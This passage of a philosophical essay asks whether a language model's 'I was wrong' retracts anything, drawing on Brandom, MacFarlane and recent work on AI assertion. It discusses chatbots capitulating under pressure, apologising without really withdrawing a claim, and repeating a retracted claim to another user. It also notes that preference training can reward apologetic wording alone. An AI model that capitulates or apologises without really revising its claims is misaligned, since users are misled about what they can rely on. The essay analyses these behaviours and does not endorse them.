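# Does an AI System That Says "I Was Wrong" Take Anything Back?

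## What does a speaker do by saying "I was wrong"?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text in reply to text. When a user objects to an answer, they often reply with "I was wrong" or "I apologise for the mistake". A person who says this usually withdraws a claim, so others are no longer entitled to cite her for it, and they may believe her a little less readily next time. It is an open question whether anything comparable happens when a model produces the same words, partly because the phrase covers several different acts even among people.

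Philosophers of language call these acts *assertion*, putting a statement forward as true, and *retraction*, withdrawing an earlier assertion, whether or not a correct one replaces it. Robert Brandom's account of assertion is especially useful here because it describes asserting in terms of what speakers owe one another and may take from one another, so we can apply it without first settling what goes on in anyone's head.

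### Assertion as a move that others keep track of

Brandom, an American philosopher, set out the account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, a speaker who asserts something licenses other people to repeat the claim, draw conclusions from it, act on it, and send anyone who doubts it back to her. She also takes on a responsibility to defend the claim if somebody properly challenges it. This is *answerability* in its basic sense: others may properly ask her for reasons, and she owes them a response.

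The two main kinds of standing are commitment and entitlement. A speaker who asserts a claim takes on a *commitment*, which binds her to the claim's consequences and to defending it under proper challenge. An *entitlement* is the right to the claim, which she has either by default or because she has justified it, and which makes it all right for others to rely on her. Someone who announces a wild guess as fact has a commitment without an entitlement. Brandom calls tracking these standings *scorekeeping*. Each participant keeps a score on everybody, including herself, and the scores can disagree, with none of them official.

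Speakers are usually entitled to their claims by default. If a colleague reports rain, nobody asks for her credentials. Brandom allows this because speakers defend claims with further claims, so if every claim needed a defence before it counted for anything, no defence could begin. A speaker therefore keeps her entitlement until someone issues a *challenge*, a move that puts it in question. The usual way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, and the challenger's entitlement to that assertion can be questioned too. If the challenger is entitled, the original claim loses its authority until the speaker vindicates it, either by giving reasons or by pointing to the person she heard it from.

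A listener who only repeats "Are you sure?" in an increasingly irritated voice has given no reason against the claim. A speaker who then drops the claim to keep the peace has *capitulated*, meaning that she has given it up because of pressure and not because of a reason against it. A capitulation and a well-grounded retraction can use exactly the same words.

Brandom defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. A person can still be committed to both, and people often are, but she is not entitled to either while she remains committed to both.

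A community might fine a speaker who keeps asserting things she cannot defend, or throw stones at her. These sanctions come from outside the practice of giving reasons. Brandom is more interested in *internal sanctions*, where the penalty is itself a change of standing, in that other people stop treating her assertions as licences. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, nobody punishes the boy in any ordinary sense, but people stop accepting his word, even when the wolf arrives and he is telling the truth.

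Some philosophers think Brandom's account of assertion commits the speaker to too much. On one rival view, the speaker presents herself as trustworthy about the matter but takes on no duty to defend the claim if challenged. This disagreement matters less for retraction than for assertion. When Ana takes her claim back, she stops others from relying on her for it, whether she had promised to defend it or had only offered herself as a reliable source.

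### The museum on Mondays

Suppose Ana tells Ben, "The museum is open on Mondays, so go on Monday." Ben read the sign at the entrance yesterday, and he answers, "It is closed on Mondays." His claim is incompatible with hers and he has good grounds for it, so he is entitled to challenge her.

Ana can now reply in several ways, and someone loosely reporting the conversation might describe any of them as "admitting it." The table gives the score a careful listener would keep on her after each reply.

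| What has happened | Ana's standing on "open on Mondays" | Ana's standing on "closed on Mondays" | The advice "go on Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the claim | Committed; entitled by default | No commitment | Ben may act on it |
| Ben challenges it | Committed; entitlement suspended | No commitment | Unsupported until she vindicates the claim |
| Bare concession: "Yes, it is closed on Mondays." | Committed; not entitled | Committed; not entitled | Still in place, unsupported |
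| Retraction: "I take back what I said." | No commitment | No commitment | Still in place, unsupported |
| Correction: "I take that back. It is closed on Mondays." | No commitment | Committed; entitled, on Ben's word | Still in place, and at odds with her new claim |
| Apology that keeps the claim: "Sorry for the confusion. It is open on Mondays." | Committed; entitlement still suspended | No commitment | Still in place, unsupported |

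The bare concession gives the oddest result. Ana has accepted Ben's claim without withdrawing her own, so she is committed to both and entitled to neither. Many readers will find this pedantic, since anyone who heard her say "Yes, it is closed on Mondays" would assume that she had dropped her earlier claim. The philosopher John MacFarlane observes that explicit retractions are rare because people take an acknowledgement of inaccuracy to carry a retraction with it. But he also notes that a speaker can cancel this assumption by saying that her claim was almost certainly false and that she is standing by it anyway. Listeners therefore infer the retraction from how people normally behave. That inference is probably right about Ana, but someone would have to check whether it holds for an unfamiliar kind of speaker.

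A *correction* is a retraction together with a replacement claim. If Ana only retracts, she is no longer committed to any claim about Mondays, and Ben has only his own memory of the sign. A correction commits her to a new claim. Her right to make that claim comes from Ben, so if a third person asks how she knows, she can properly refer the question to him. If Ben misread the sign, her new claim fails along with his.

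The last column is easy to forget because none of the four replies mentions the advice. When Ana withdraws "open on Mondays", she removes the reason she gave for going on Monday, but the advice was a separate act, and Ben could still follow it. A sensible speaker would add, "so don't go on Monday". If Ana corrects herself about the opening hours and then proposes to meet on the museum steps on Monday at ten, Ben will wonder whether she understood her own correction.

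As for the apology that keeps the claim, it leaves the score where Ben's challenge left it. Ana has been polite about the muddle, and her politeness may be perfectly sincere, but she has neither defended the claim nor given it up. (What else an apology needs in order to be one is a matter for theories of apology, which have more to do with owning a wrong than with withdrawing a statement.)

The scoring has trouble with cases where people lose the right to a conclusion and then get it back, as happens in everyday reasoning. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, uses the example of a bird called Tweety. From "Tweety is a bird" we may conclude that Tweety can fly. We must give up that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, but we may draw it again when we learn that the penguin has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account allows for the loss but not the recovery.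 If commitment to one claim simply precludes entitlement to another, as in the definition of incompatibility above, it is hard to see how a further commitment could restore that entitlement. Anyone who uses the score as a test of sincerity needs to allow for such recoveries. Suppose Ana retracts her claim that the museum is open, then finds a notice that it opens on Mondays throughout August, and says once more that it is open. Because she has a new reason, her return to the old claim is no evidence that the retraction was empty, as it might be if she had none.

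### "It was false" and "I had no business saying it"

So far "I was wrong" has meant that the claim was false. People also use it to admit that they should not have made the claim. Brandom separates these two assessments. Listeners can ask whether the speaker is to blame for making the assertion, which depends on whether she had reasons, evidence or some other justification for it. They can also ask whether the assertion is correct, meaning that things are as it represents them. He thinks any theory of meaning must pass the basic test of explaining this second kind of correctness, which good grounds do not guarantee.

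Whether a claim is true and whether the speaker had a right to make it are separate questions. Suppose Ana checked the museum's website that morning, but the museum had changed its hours the week before without updating the page. She had every right to say it was open on Mondays, even though her claim was false. Now suppose the museum does open on Mondays, but Ana had no idea about the hours and said so only to sound helpful. Her claim was true, but she had no right to make it, and if Ben asked how she knew, she would have to admit that she didn't.

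In the website case, Ana should retract her statement, but she has no fault to confess. MacFarlane gives a similar example. The evidence suggests that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and you say so. Then Aunt Sally calls to say that he has broken his leg. You take the statement back, but nobody can reasonably complain that you made it. In the guess case, by contrast, Ana has nothing false to withdraw, but she ought to tell Ben not to rely on her. "I was wrong to say that" would be a good way to do it.

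The internal sanction, a loss of trust in the speaker, should depend more on the speaker's grounds for the claim than on whether it was true. A listener has little reason to doubt what Ana says about museums in future if she relied on one outdated web page, but he has excellent reason if she habitually invents opening hours, even when she happens to guess right. If he hears only "I was wrong", he cannot tell which of these happened, so he doesn't know how much less to trust her.

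### What a retraction undoes

MacFarlane describes retraction as an act aimed at an earlier act. Retracting a question frees the listener from having to answer it, and retracting an offer takes back a permission. A speaker who retracts an assertion disowns the commitment that came with it. She no longer has to answer challenges to the claim, because she has in effect conceded, and other people may no longer rely on her authority for it. But a retraction cannot undo everything. If Ben had already taken the bus to the museum by the time Ana withdrew her claim, he might still hold her morally accountable for the wasted trip.

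Retraction differs from a change of belief because it is aimed at a particular past act. A belief is a state, and a person can stop holding it without noticing. MacFarlane imagines Jim, who asserts that tomatoes are vegetables but declines to say so when somebody asks him again later. Jim may well have stopped believing it, but he has not retracted his assertion, and he remains answerable for it until he does. On MacFarlane's view, a speaker can also sincerely retract a claim that she still thinks is true, perhaps because she does not want the burden of defending it or does not want others to depend on her word.

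Under MacFarlane's rule, a speaker who asserted p in one context (c1) and is now considering it in another (c2) must retract the assertion if p is not true as used at c1 and assessed from c2. The second context makes no difference to a claim about a shop's opening hours, because the hours don't depend on who is looking back. MacFarlane designed the rule for matters of taste, where he thinks the second context does make a difference. Suppose a ten-year-old boy who loves fish sticks says they are tasty, but by twenty he no longer likes them. On MacFarlane's theory, he must now retract the remark, although he was entitled to make it. However, in experiments on sentences about what "might" be the case, ordinary speakers tended to find retraction appropriate where such a theory requires it, but did not agree that the speaker was required to retract.

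*Nevermind*, a philosophical study of retraction as a speech act, describes a dilemma for speakers. They need to retract to behave responsibly in conversation, but retracting makes them lose face and takes conversational and mental effort. The study also treats a retraction as a proposal to update what the parties take for granted between them, which takes effect if the others accept it. This fits the museum case, in which Ben will still turn up on Monday if he wasn't listening, however clearly Ana took her claim back.

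Logicians and computer scientists have built simpler versions of the same bookkeeping. In the dialogue games that Charles Hamblin introduced around 1970, and that Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed in the 1990s, each player has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements the player has to stand by. The list need not match the player's beliefs. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) implements a game of this kind in software, following rules by Henry Prakken. Players have six moves: claim, why, since, question, concede and retract. Players add a statement to their store by claiming it, offering it as a reason with "since", or conceding it when the opponent has claimed it, and they remove a statement by retracting it. A player asked "why?" may give reasons or retract.

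Concession and retraction are therefore separate operations on the list, as in the museum table. The awkward result seldom matters in the software, because a debate ends as soon as a player concedes the opponent's opening claim or retracts their own.

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). When crowdworkers compared excerpts for persuasiveness, the nine model set-ups took the top nine places. Under the rules of the game, the models did substantially worse and the students competed well. A player loses such a debate by conceding or retracting at the decisive point, so a low formal rank means that the player did this more often than it made others do so. The result may not hold for current models, which are well ahead of these. A more lasting limitation is that the rules record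 that a claim left the store but not why, so capitulation and a retraction for good reason get the same entry. In addition, a separate component, also built on a language model, maintains the store instead of the debating model. It sorts each sentence into one of the six moves and updates the store, and the software then passes the result back to the debater.

Belief comes back into the picture with Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, who give a formal definition of what has become of a past assertion. They work in two steps. At step 0 a speaker asserts a claim to someone. At step 1 the speaker's beliefs may have changed, and the assertion then has one of these statuses:

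- *Maintained*: the speaker still believes the claim.
- *Retracted*: the speaker no longer believes it, thinks that the listener would still find it credible, and tells the listener that it is false.
- *Not retracted*: the speaker no longer believes it, thinks that the listener would still find it credible, and does not tell the listener.

If the listener would not find the claim credible anyway, there is no belief to correct and the assertion gets no status at all.

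In their example, a legal assistant relying on an outdated rule tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. Icard and colleagues prove that the assistant can stay silent without violating an ordinary duty of honesty, which requires only that a speaker believe each statement when she makes it. The original statement was honest, and silence adds no dishonest one. They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*, under which a speaker must retract an assertion she no longer believes. Under a moral theory that considers only outcomes, the assistant must also retract while the client can still meet the deadline, but not after the date has passed, since a retraction would then prevent no harm. Under persistent honesty, the assistant must retract in both cases. Some professions already have a similar rule. For example, the American Bar Association's model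 rules require a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that she has made to a tribunal.

The definition is clear, but it is narrower than ordinary usage in at least two ways. First, the speaker retracts by telling the listener that the claim is false, so "I take that back, I'm no longer sure" does not count. Second, a speaker who still believes the claim has not retracted it, whatever she says. Suppose Ben had never seen the sign but had kept pressing, and Ana said "Fine, I take it back" while still believing that the museum was open. Her claim would be removed from a commitment store. MacFarlane would also say that she had withdrawn it, and he would find nothing insincere in that. Under Icard and colleagues' definition, she maintains the assertion because she still believes it.

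I don't think either side has made a mistake, because their verdicts serve different needs. Ben wants to know whether he may still hold Ana to the claim, and the public record is enough for that. Someone who wants to predict what Ana will tell the next person about Mondays would do better to consider what she believes.

### Speakers with nothing to admit

A person can also replace one claim with another without admitting any error. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), the philosopher Huw Price imagines a community that illustrates this. Its members voice opinions in sentences that look like assertions. They criticise one another for saying what they do not believe, and for holding opinions that fit together badly or lack support by the speaker's own standards. But they lack a third norm, under which it is incorrect to assert something that is not so. When two of them disagree, neither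 thinks that somebody must be at fault. They treat all subjects roughly as other people treat a preference for tea over coffee.

In this community, Ana says that the museum is open on Mondays and Ben says that it is closed. Both are sincere and have grounds for what they say, and the conversation moves on. Later Ana sees the sign and starts saying "closed". She has changed her mind, but she has nothing to take back. Her earlier remark still meets every standard the community has, since it was sincere and well supported when she made it. "I used to say open and now I say closed" would fully describe what happened. The words "I was wrong" would have no use in her language, unless she meant that she had been insincere or careless.

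For Price, the missing norm is what makes disagreement matter to speakers. Where it is in force, Ben's "closed" gives Ana a reason to think that one of them has made a mistake, and so a reason to resolve the disagreement. Admitting error therefore takes more than a new opinion. The speaker has to treat the old claim and the new one as incompatible answers to the same question, and to judge that the old one failed a standard that applied to it all along, whatever her evidence was at the time. Observers who see only that Ana said "open" in the morning and "closed" in the afternoon cannot tell whether she has done this. They would learn more from how she treats the morning's remark when somebody brings it up.

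### A chat model's side of the conversation

A chat model produces "I was wrong" quite differently from Ana, who has a memory, a reputation and plans for Monday. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The text available to the model in a conversation is its *context*, which normally includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any instructions from the developer. The computation also depends on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

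If a model tells Ben that the museum is open on Mondays, then apologizes when he objects, its original sentence stays in the context, followed by the objection and the apology. Later replies in that conversation can draw on all three. A new conversation with somebody else starts from the same weights, with no trace of the exchange unless the developer has added stored notes. Philosophers dispute whether the model asserted anything at all.

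Chat models may learn apologetic wording from training on human preferences. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers commonly have people compare alternative replies, then adjust the model's weights to make replies like the preferred ones more probable. If these people like a gracious admission after an objection, such admissions will become more common. Whether anything besides the wording changes depends on what else the training rewarded.

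Developers can also *prefill* text, which means writing part of the model's side of the conversation themselves. Some interfaces let them write the opening of a reply for the model to continue, and many let them supply whole earlier replies. A developer can enter "The museum is open on Mondays" as the model's previous answer, add Ben's objection, and receive an apology for a sentence the model never produced.

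## Can a language model hold a commitment that it could revise?

Anyone who retracts a claim must first have made one. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot about the museum instead of Ana. The chatbot says it is open on Mondays, Ben objects, and the chatbot replies, "I was wrong." If the first answer didn't commit the chatbot to anything, the reply takes nothing back, even if Ana would have used the same words.

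The case that chatbots make assertions is stronger than it may sound. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) points out that chatbots stay in use because their output is informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, since people often complain about falsehoods in an answer to a factual question but not in a short story. And chatbots behave rather like people who assert things. They defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting themselves in the next sentence, and take a claim back when someone shows that it lacks support.

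If we count a chatbot's retractions as evidence that it makes assertions, we can't then use those assertions as evidence that the retractions are real. Williams and Bayne themselves don't conclude from behaviour alone that a chatbot has the status of a speaker, and several philosophers have argued that it lacks something a speaker needs.

### Does a chatbot have anything to lose?

Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because the purpose of its outputs is to be probable. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive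 function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still can't be sanctioned.

On their account, people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to their tracking it, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users notice how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may count as sensitive to this because human ratings shape them during training. But chatbots don't meet the third condition, because losing credibility isn't bad for them.

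To show why this matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading seems off. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it would be odd to say they are penalising it, or that it asserts anything. They don't offer a full account of what it takes to have interests, but Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think current systems meet either condition.

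It is unclear whether a user's lost trust is a sanction on a chatbot. Suppose Ben silently decides never to ask the chatbot about museums again. His decision doesn't change the chatbot's next reply. If he made the same decision about Ana, she would lose something even if she never found out, because one fewer friend would take her word. If Ben types "I can't rely on you any more", the sentence enters the context and may change the replies that follow. The chatbot is then sensitive to his opinion for the length of that conversation, but it is still hard to say what it has lost.

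Training looks more promising because its effects last. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain how preference training turns raters' comparisons of answers into scores. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. They do this by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

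Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the raters preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The developers then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its answers score highly, with a deduction for differing too much from the model they started with.

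A low score therefore changes how the chatbot will answer other people, which Ben's disappointment does not. But the raters are usually not the people the chatbot misled, and the procedure does not depend on the chatbot having anything to lose. If a doctor gave a habitual exaggerator a drug that made him speak accurately, she would change how he speaks without holding him to account for anything he had said. Ana, by contrast, becomes more careful after a mistake partly because she minds having misled Ben. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model does not understand the reward signal as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it.

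The argument may be weaker for systems that have a task to complete. Butlin and Viebahn discuss two chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Suppose instead that Ben has an AI assistant that needs his approval before it buys tickets. If he stops believing its reports, he will stop approving purchases, and the assistant's lost credibility will keep it from finishing the job. It is less clear whether this is bad for the assistant. A lift that jams between floors also fails to get where it was going, and we don't think that is bad for the lift. Anyone who claims that the failure is bad for the assistant would have to show that it cares about its goal in some sense in which the lift does not.

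Brandom's internal sanctions don't avoid this problem, because they apply only to someone who already has a standing to lose. The boy who cried wolf had such a standing, so losing it was a sanction even if he didn't suffer from it. Villagers who stop consulting a broken thermometer aren't sanctioning it. So Ben's decision to stop treating the chatbot's answers as licences is an internal sanction only if the chatbot was already a speaker, which is what we wanted to find out.

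On Butlin and Viebahn's account, then, "I was wrong" works like a warning light that comes on after a gauge has given a bad reading. The warning may itself be inaccurate, but Ben should heed it if such warnings are usually accurate. It doesn't release the chatbot from a duty to defend its first answer, because the chatbot never had that duty.

### The trained parrot

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's theory to argue that machines cannot assert anything. Their argument has two premises:

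1. To assert a claim is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying the claim to others.
2. Nobody can properly hold a machine responsible for what it does.

They conclude that machines cannot assert, and that a machine's output does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.

Sparrow and Flenady support the first premise with Brandom's example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child has no idea that she should now grab her favourite toy and run, so she doesn't really mean what she says. They note that most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise. They accept it themselves because they think responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and that others could punish. We tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices, and it is unclear what it would mean for something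 that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but their argument needs only the premise, which readers may accept for other reasons.

They compare AI systems to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. When a person says the same thing, we can also use her claim as a premise of our own and hold her to it. We can use a machine's output in this way only when a person vouches for it and so becomes answerable for it. If the claim is disputed, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched for it, but it does not justify the claim. She needs reasons for trusting the machine, and a good track record may be enough.

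The argument works only if "responsible" means the same thing in both premises. In the first, it means answerable, or owing other people reasons, but the case for the second is about remorse and punishment. Someone could agree that it makes no sense to punish a chatbot and still wonder whether Ben may properly ask it how it knows. Sparrow and Flenady reply in effect that being answerable and being open to blame go together, since people blame one another for careless judgements and professions punish serious ones. That is true of people, but it doesn't rule out something that owes reasons without being open to blame.

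They also remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light, or bear responsibility for failing to stop. Developers already connect models to other software and devices, so the inability to stop is probably temporary. The remaining claim, that ChatGPT cannot bear responsibility, repeats the second premise.

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, whoever vouched for the chatbot has to do any retracting. Suppose Ben told a friend that the museum was open because of the chatbot's answer. When "I was wrong" appears on his screen, he has some evidence against a claim he made himself, and he ought to ring his friend and take it back.

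### Is it rude to close the tab?

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases his argument on what speakers owe their listeners. He defines *discursive respect* as a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goal and to act accordingly. If Ben wants to plan a visit, Ana shows this respect by trying to give him an answer that is true and useful for his purpose. The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

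1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models cannot make assertions.

A liar still asserts, on this view, because he exercises the ability while falsely presenting himself as cooperative.

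Some philosophers reply that it doesn't matter whether the speaker has the right attitudes. A passenger learns the gate number from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. They say the computer's announcement can be called a "quasi-assertion", since it serves the same purpose. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, his argument applies to it too, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps closer to the signals of macaques than to a person giving her word.

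Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. When a joint activity depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect from the other party owes it in return. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then walk off as he starts to answer, you have wronged him slightly. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them the same. But a user who closes the tab halfway through an answer owes the chatbot no apology or explanation. Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, or anything that plays the same role.

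The step from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for us" is open to question. Almotahari himself allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return, because the adult is better able to move the conversation forward and the arrangement is not unfair. A system that never tires and loses nothing when the user leaves might be another exception. He suggests that chatbots are not owed respect because disrespect can't make them feel small and so can't harm them. But a system that can't be harmed could still give proper weight to its user's goals. His explanation again raises Butlin and Viebahn's question of whether anything can be bad for a chatbot.

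Almotahari also notes that models produce falsehoods because they are trained to continue text plausibly, without regard to truth. That describes the initial training well, but it is less convincing about models that developers have then trained for correctness. This is why Butlin and Viebahn allow that the outputs of these models may have a descriptive function.

He describes his claim about respect as a version of a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." The remark also suggests that admitting an error requires some commitment to getting things right, even when there are no listeners. If Ana finds that she has written the wrong opening hours in her own diary, she will be annoyed and correct them, although she has misled nobody. She holds herself to a standard that her note failed to meet. Without that commitment,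 she would be like a member of Price's imagined community, with a new opinion but no error to admit.

Whether a computer could care depends on what caring involves. If it requires feelings, we would first have to settle whether computers can have any. If it is a matter of conduct, such as checking one's work without being asked and refusing to let a contradiction stand, then Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn is a generalisation about the computers of his day, and some later system might be an exception.

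On Almotahari's view, a chatbot's "I was wrong" can at most be a reliable signal that no one vouches for. Haugeland's remark suggests that the chatbot replaces one sentence with another without caring that the first was false. Schlangen (2025) sets a stricter requirement, arguing that assertion requires personhood and that chatbots can therefore produce only "loose talk", which would include their admissions of error.

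### If the words mean nothing

So far we have assumed that the chatbot's sentence means that the museum is open on Mondays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this assumption in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that she is looking at an animal. It is a cricket or baseball bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her audience reasonably understood her differently. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could have meant something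 else, and communities use the same string under different conventions. A "boot" is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be part of a car. They think only a speaker's intention can determine which convention applies when she produces the word.

Some philosophers reply that chatbots borrow their meanings, just as people can refer to Aristotle without having met him by deferring to others who use the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that deference still relies on someone's intention. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the speaker's intention determines what she has reported. But a chatbot's sentence usually has no single earlier speaker whose intention could settle its meaning.

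But it does usually have a user. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for this when they discuss "Malik is quite tall", which might mean tall for a five-year-old or tall for a human being. They say that the meaning of such a sentence is indeterminate when a model outputs it, assuming that the output isn't piggybacking on the user's prompt. Most chatbot answers follow a prompt. Ben's question has already settled which museum he means and what he means by "open", so an answer could perhaps get quite a lot of its meaning from his question.

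Their second premise is open to challenge too. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that found internal states in language models corresponding to tasks, such as translating a text or naming a country's capital. Researchers could start or interrupt a task by intervening on these states, so the states may play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. They are far from an intention to tell Ben something, but they make it harder to flatly deny that models have intentions. Arai and Tsugawa avoid the issue by starting from Brandom's theory of meaning, in which a sentence gets its content from norms and from the inferences that language users draw with it, not from the speaker's mental states.

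If the outputs really are meaningless, "I was wrong" doesn't refer to any earlier claim, so it is not even a false statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs. Ben may learn that he should stay at home on Monday, much as he might from tea leaves that happened to be reliable.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but he thinks users engage with it through make-believe. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him write it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded. Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a conversation without believing that the program was a person, as a child may imagine that a doll is a baby.

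In games like this, the chatbot is a *prop*, an object whose real properties determine what players should imagine. It needs no intentions for this, just as a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. We can also learn about the real world from props. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Similarly, a user who imagines that Siri, Apple's assistant, is telling her the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou.

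When the chatbot outputs "I was wrong", a character in the game takes back its claim, but nobody really withdraws anything, just as nobody really dies when Brutus strikes with the banana. Ben can still learn from the change in the chatbot's output, as long as the output tracks the museum's real opening hours.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator. He has to say that the chatbot is just a better prop, whereas they think it is actually closer to being a speaker. His account does explain why a user can find a retraction convincing without thinking that anyone made it. He limits the account to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

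### Speaking for somebody else

We might instead look for a human speaker behind the chatbot. Philip Nickel, who proposed this in 2013, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. A chatbot would likewise be a proxy for the people or company behind it, and its "I was wrong" would be their retraction.

This works best where the organisation clearly stands behind the output. For example, a police department might use an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorse every fine it issues. Williams and Bayne argue that an ordinary chatbot has no such principal, because nobody at the company wrote or approved the answer Ben received. They add an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who merely reads out a script asserts nothing himself, but chatbots do far more than that. A proxy who can choose the words makes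 assertions about what the principal thinks, and so needs the same abilities as any other asserter.

The company's own score would also become very strange. Its chatbot might tell Ben that the museum is open, retract this when he objects, and give Carla the original answer ten minutes later. If the company is the speaker, it has taken back the claim to one customer and is repeating it to another. A person who did that knowingly would be dishonest, but probably no one at the company knows about either conversation. (Courts may still hold a company to what its chatbot says, for reasons that don't depend on this theory of speech.)

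Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that the proxy account fits some exchanges. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks she cannot reasonably hold Amazon responsible. Speakers owe the truth of their claims to the particular person they are talking to, and here nobody seems to owe the listener anything. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap" and presents it as a dilemma. Either chatbots don't speak, in which case we have no language for what they do, or, as he prefers, we must widen our notion of responsibility to include them.

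Nickel's case relies heavily on an imagined future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner, so that Amazon can fairly say it needs more time. An ordinary conversation with a current chatbot does not change its weights, so this excuse is weaker for its developer. Even where the developer is not answerable for a remark, the chatbot may not be either, and Nickel allows that perhaps nobody is. We also have intelligible, if unflattering, words for what a chatbot is when it doesn't count as a speaker, such as "instrument" and "prop".

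In one of Löhr's examples, a user complains that a film did not start at 8 pm and the assistant apologises. In another, it promises to be more careful about the time in future. If chatbots don't speak, the assistant has only produced words that resemble an apology and a promise. If we widen the concept of responsibility to include chatbots, the assistant has withdrawn a claim for which it was answerable to the user, but it is also bound by its promise. A system that may carry nothing over into the next conversation would struggle to keep that promise.

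Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call *proto-assertion*. A proto-asserter's speech has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree. For example, a toddler who is asked what she did today may answer, "Zoo!" She only partly understands her words, has little idea of what her listener knows, and hardly cares about her credibility. But she is doing more than making a noise, and she can learn when an adult tells her that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of features.

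Other philosophers insist that one either asserts or doesn't, as with promising or betting. The thermometer is also a problem, because people track its credibility and it responds, which perhaps makes it a proto-asserter too. Williams and Bayne can at least reply that it doesn't explain its readings or defend them against objections, and that it has no separate way of telling stories.

If they are right, "I was wrong" is a partial retraction, and we need to know which parts of a full retraction it includes. A toddler who accepts the correction may say "rhino" next week, although she can't explain why. A chatbot may explain the difference between the animals well, then call the same picture a dinosaur in a new conversation. Calling them both proto-asserters would hide whether the correction lasts, which matters most to someone who wants to rely on it.

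### Who has to keep score?

Brandom's theory might seem to make it easier for a chatbot to have commitments, because on his account people have commitments by treating one another as having them. Ben can ask the chatbot for reasons, compare its later answers with its earlier ones, and stop counting a claim among its commitments when it says "I was wrong". Perhaps being treated this way is enough for the chatbot to be committed.

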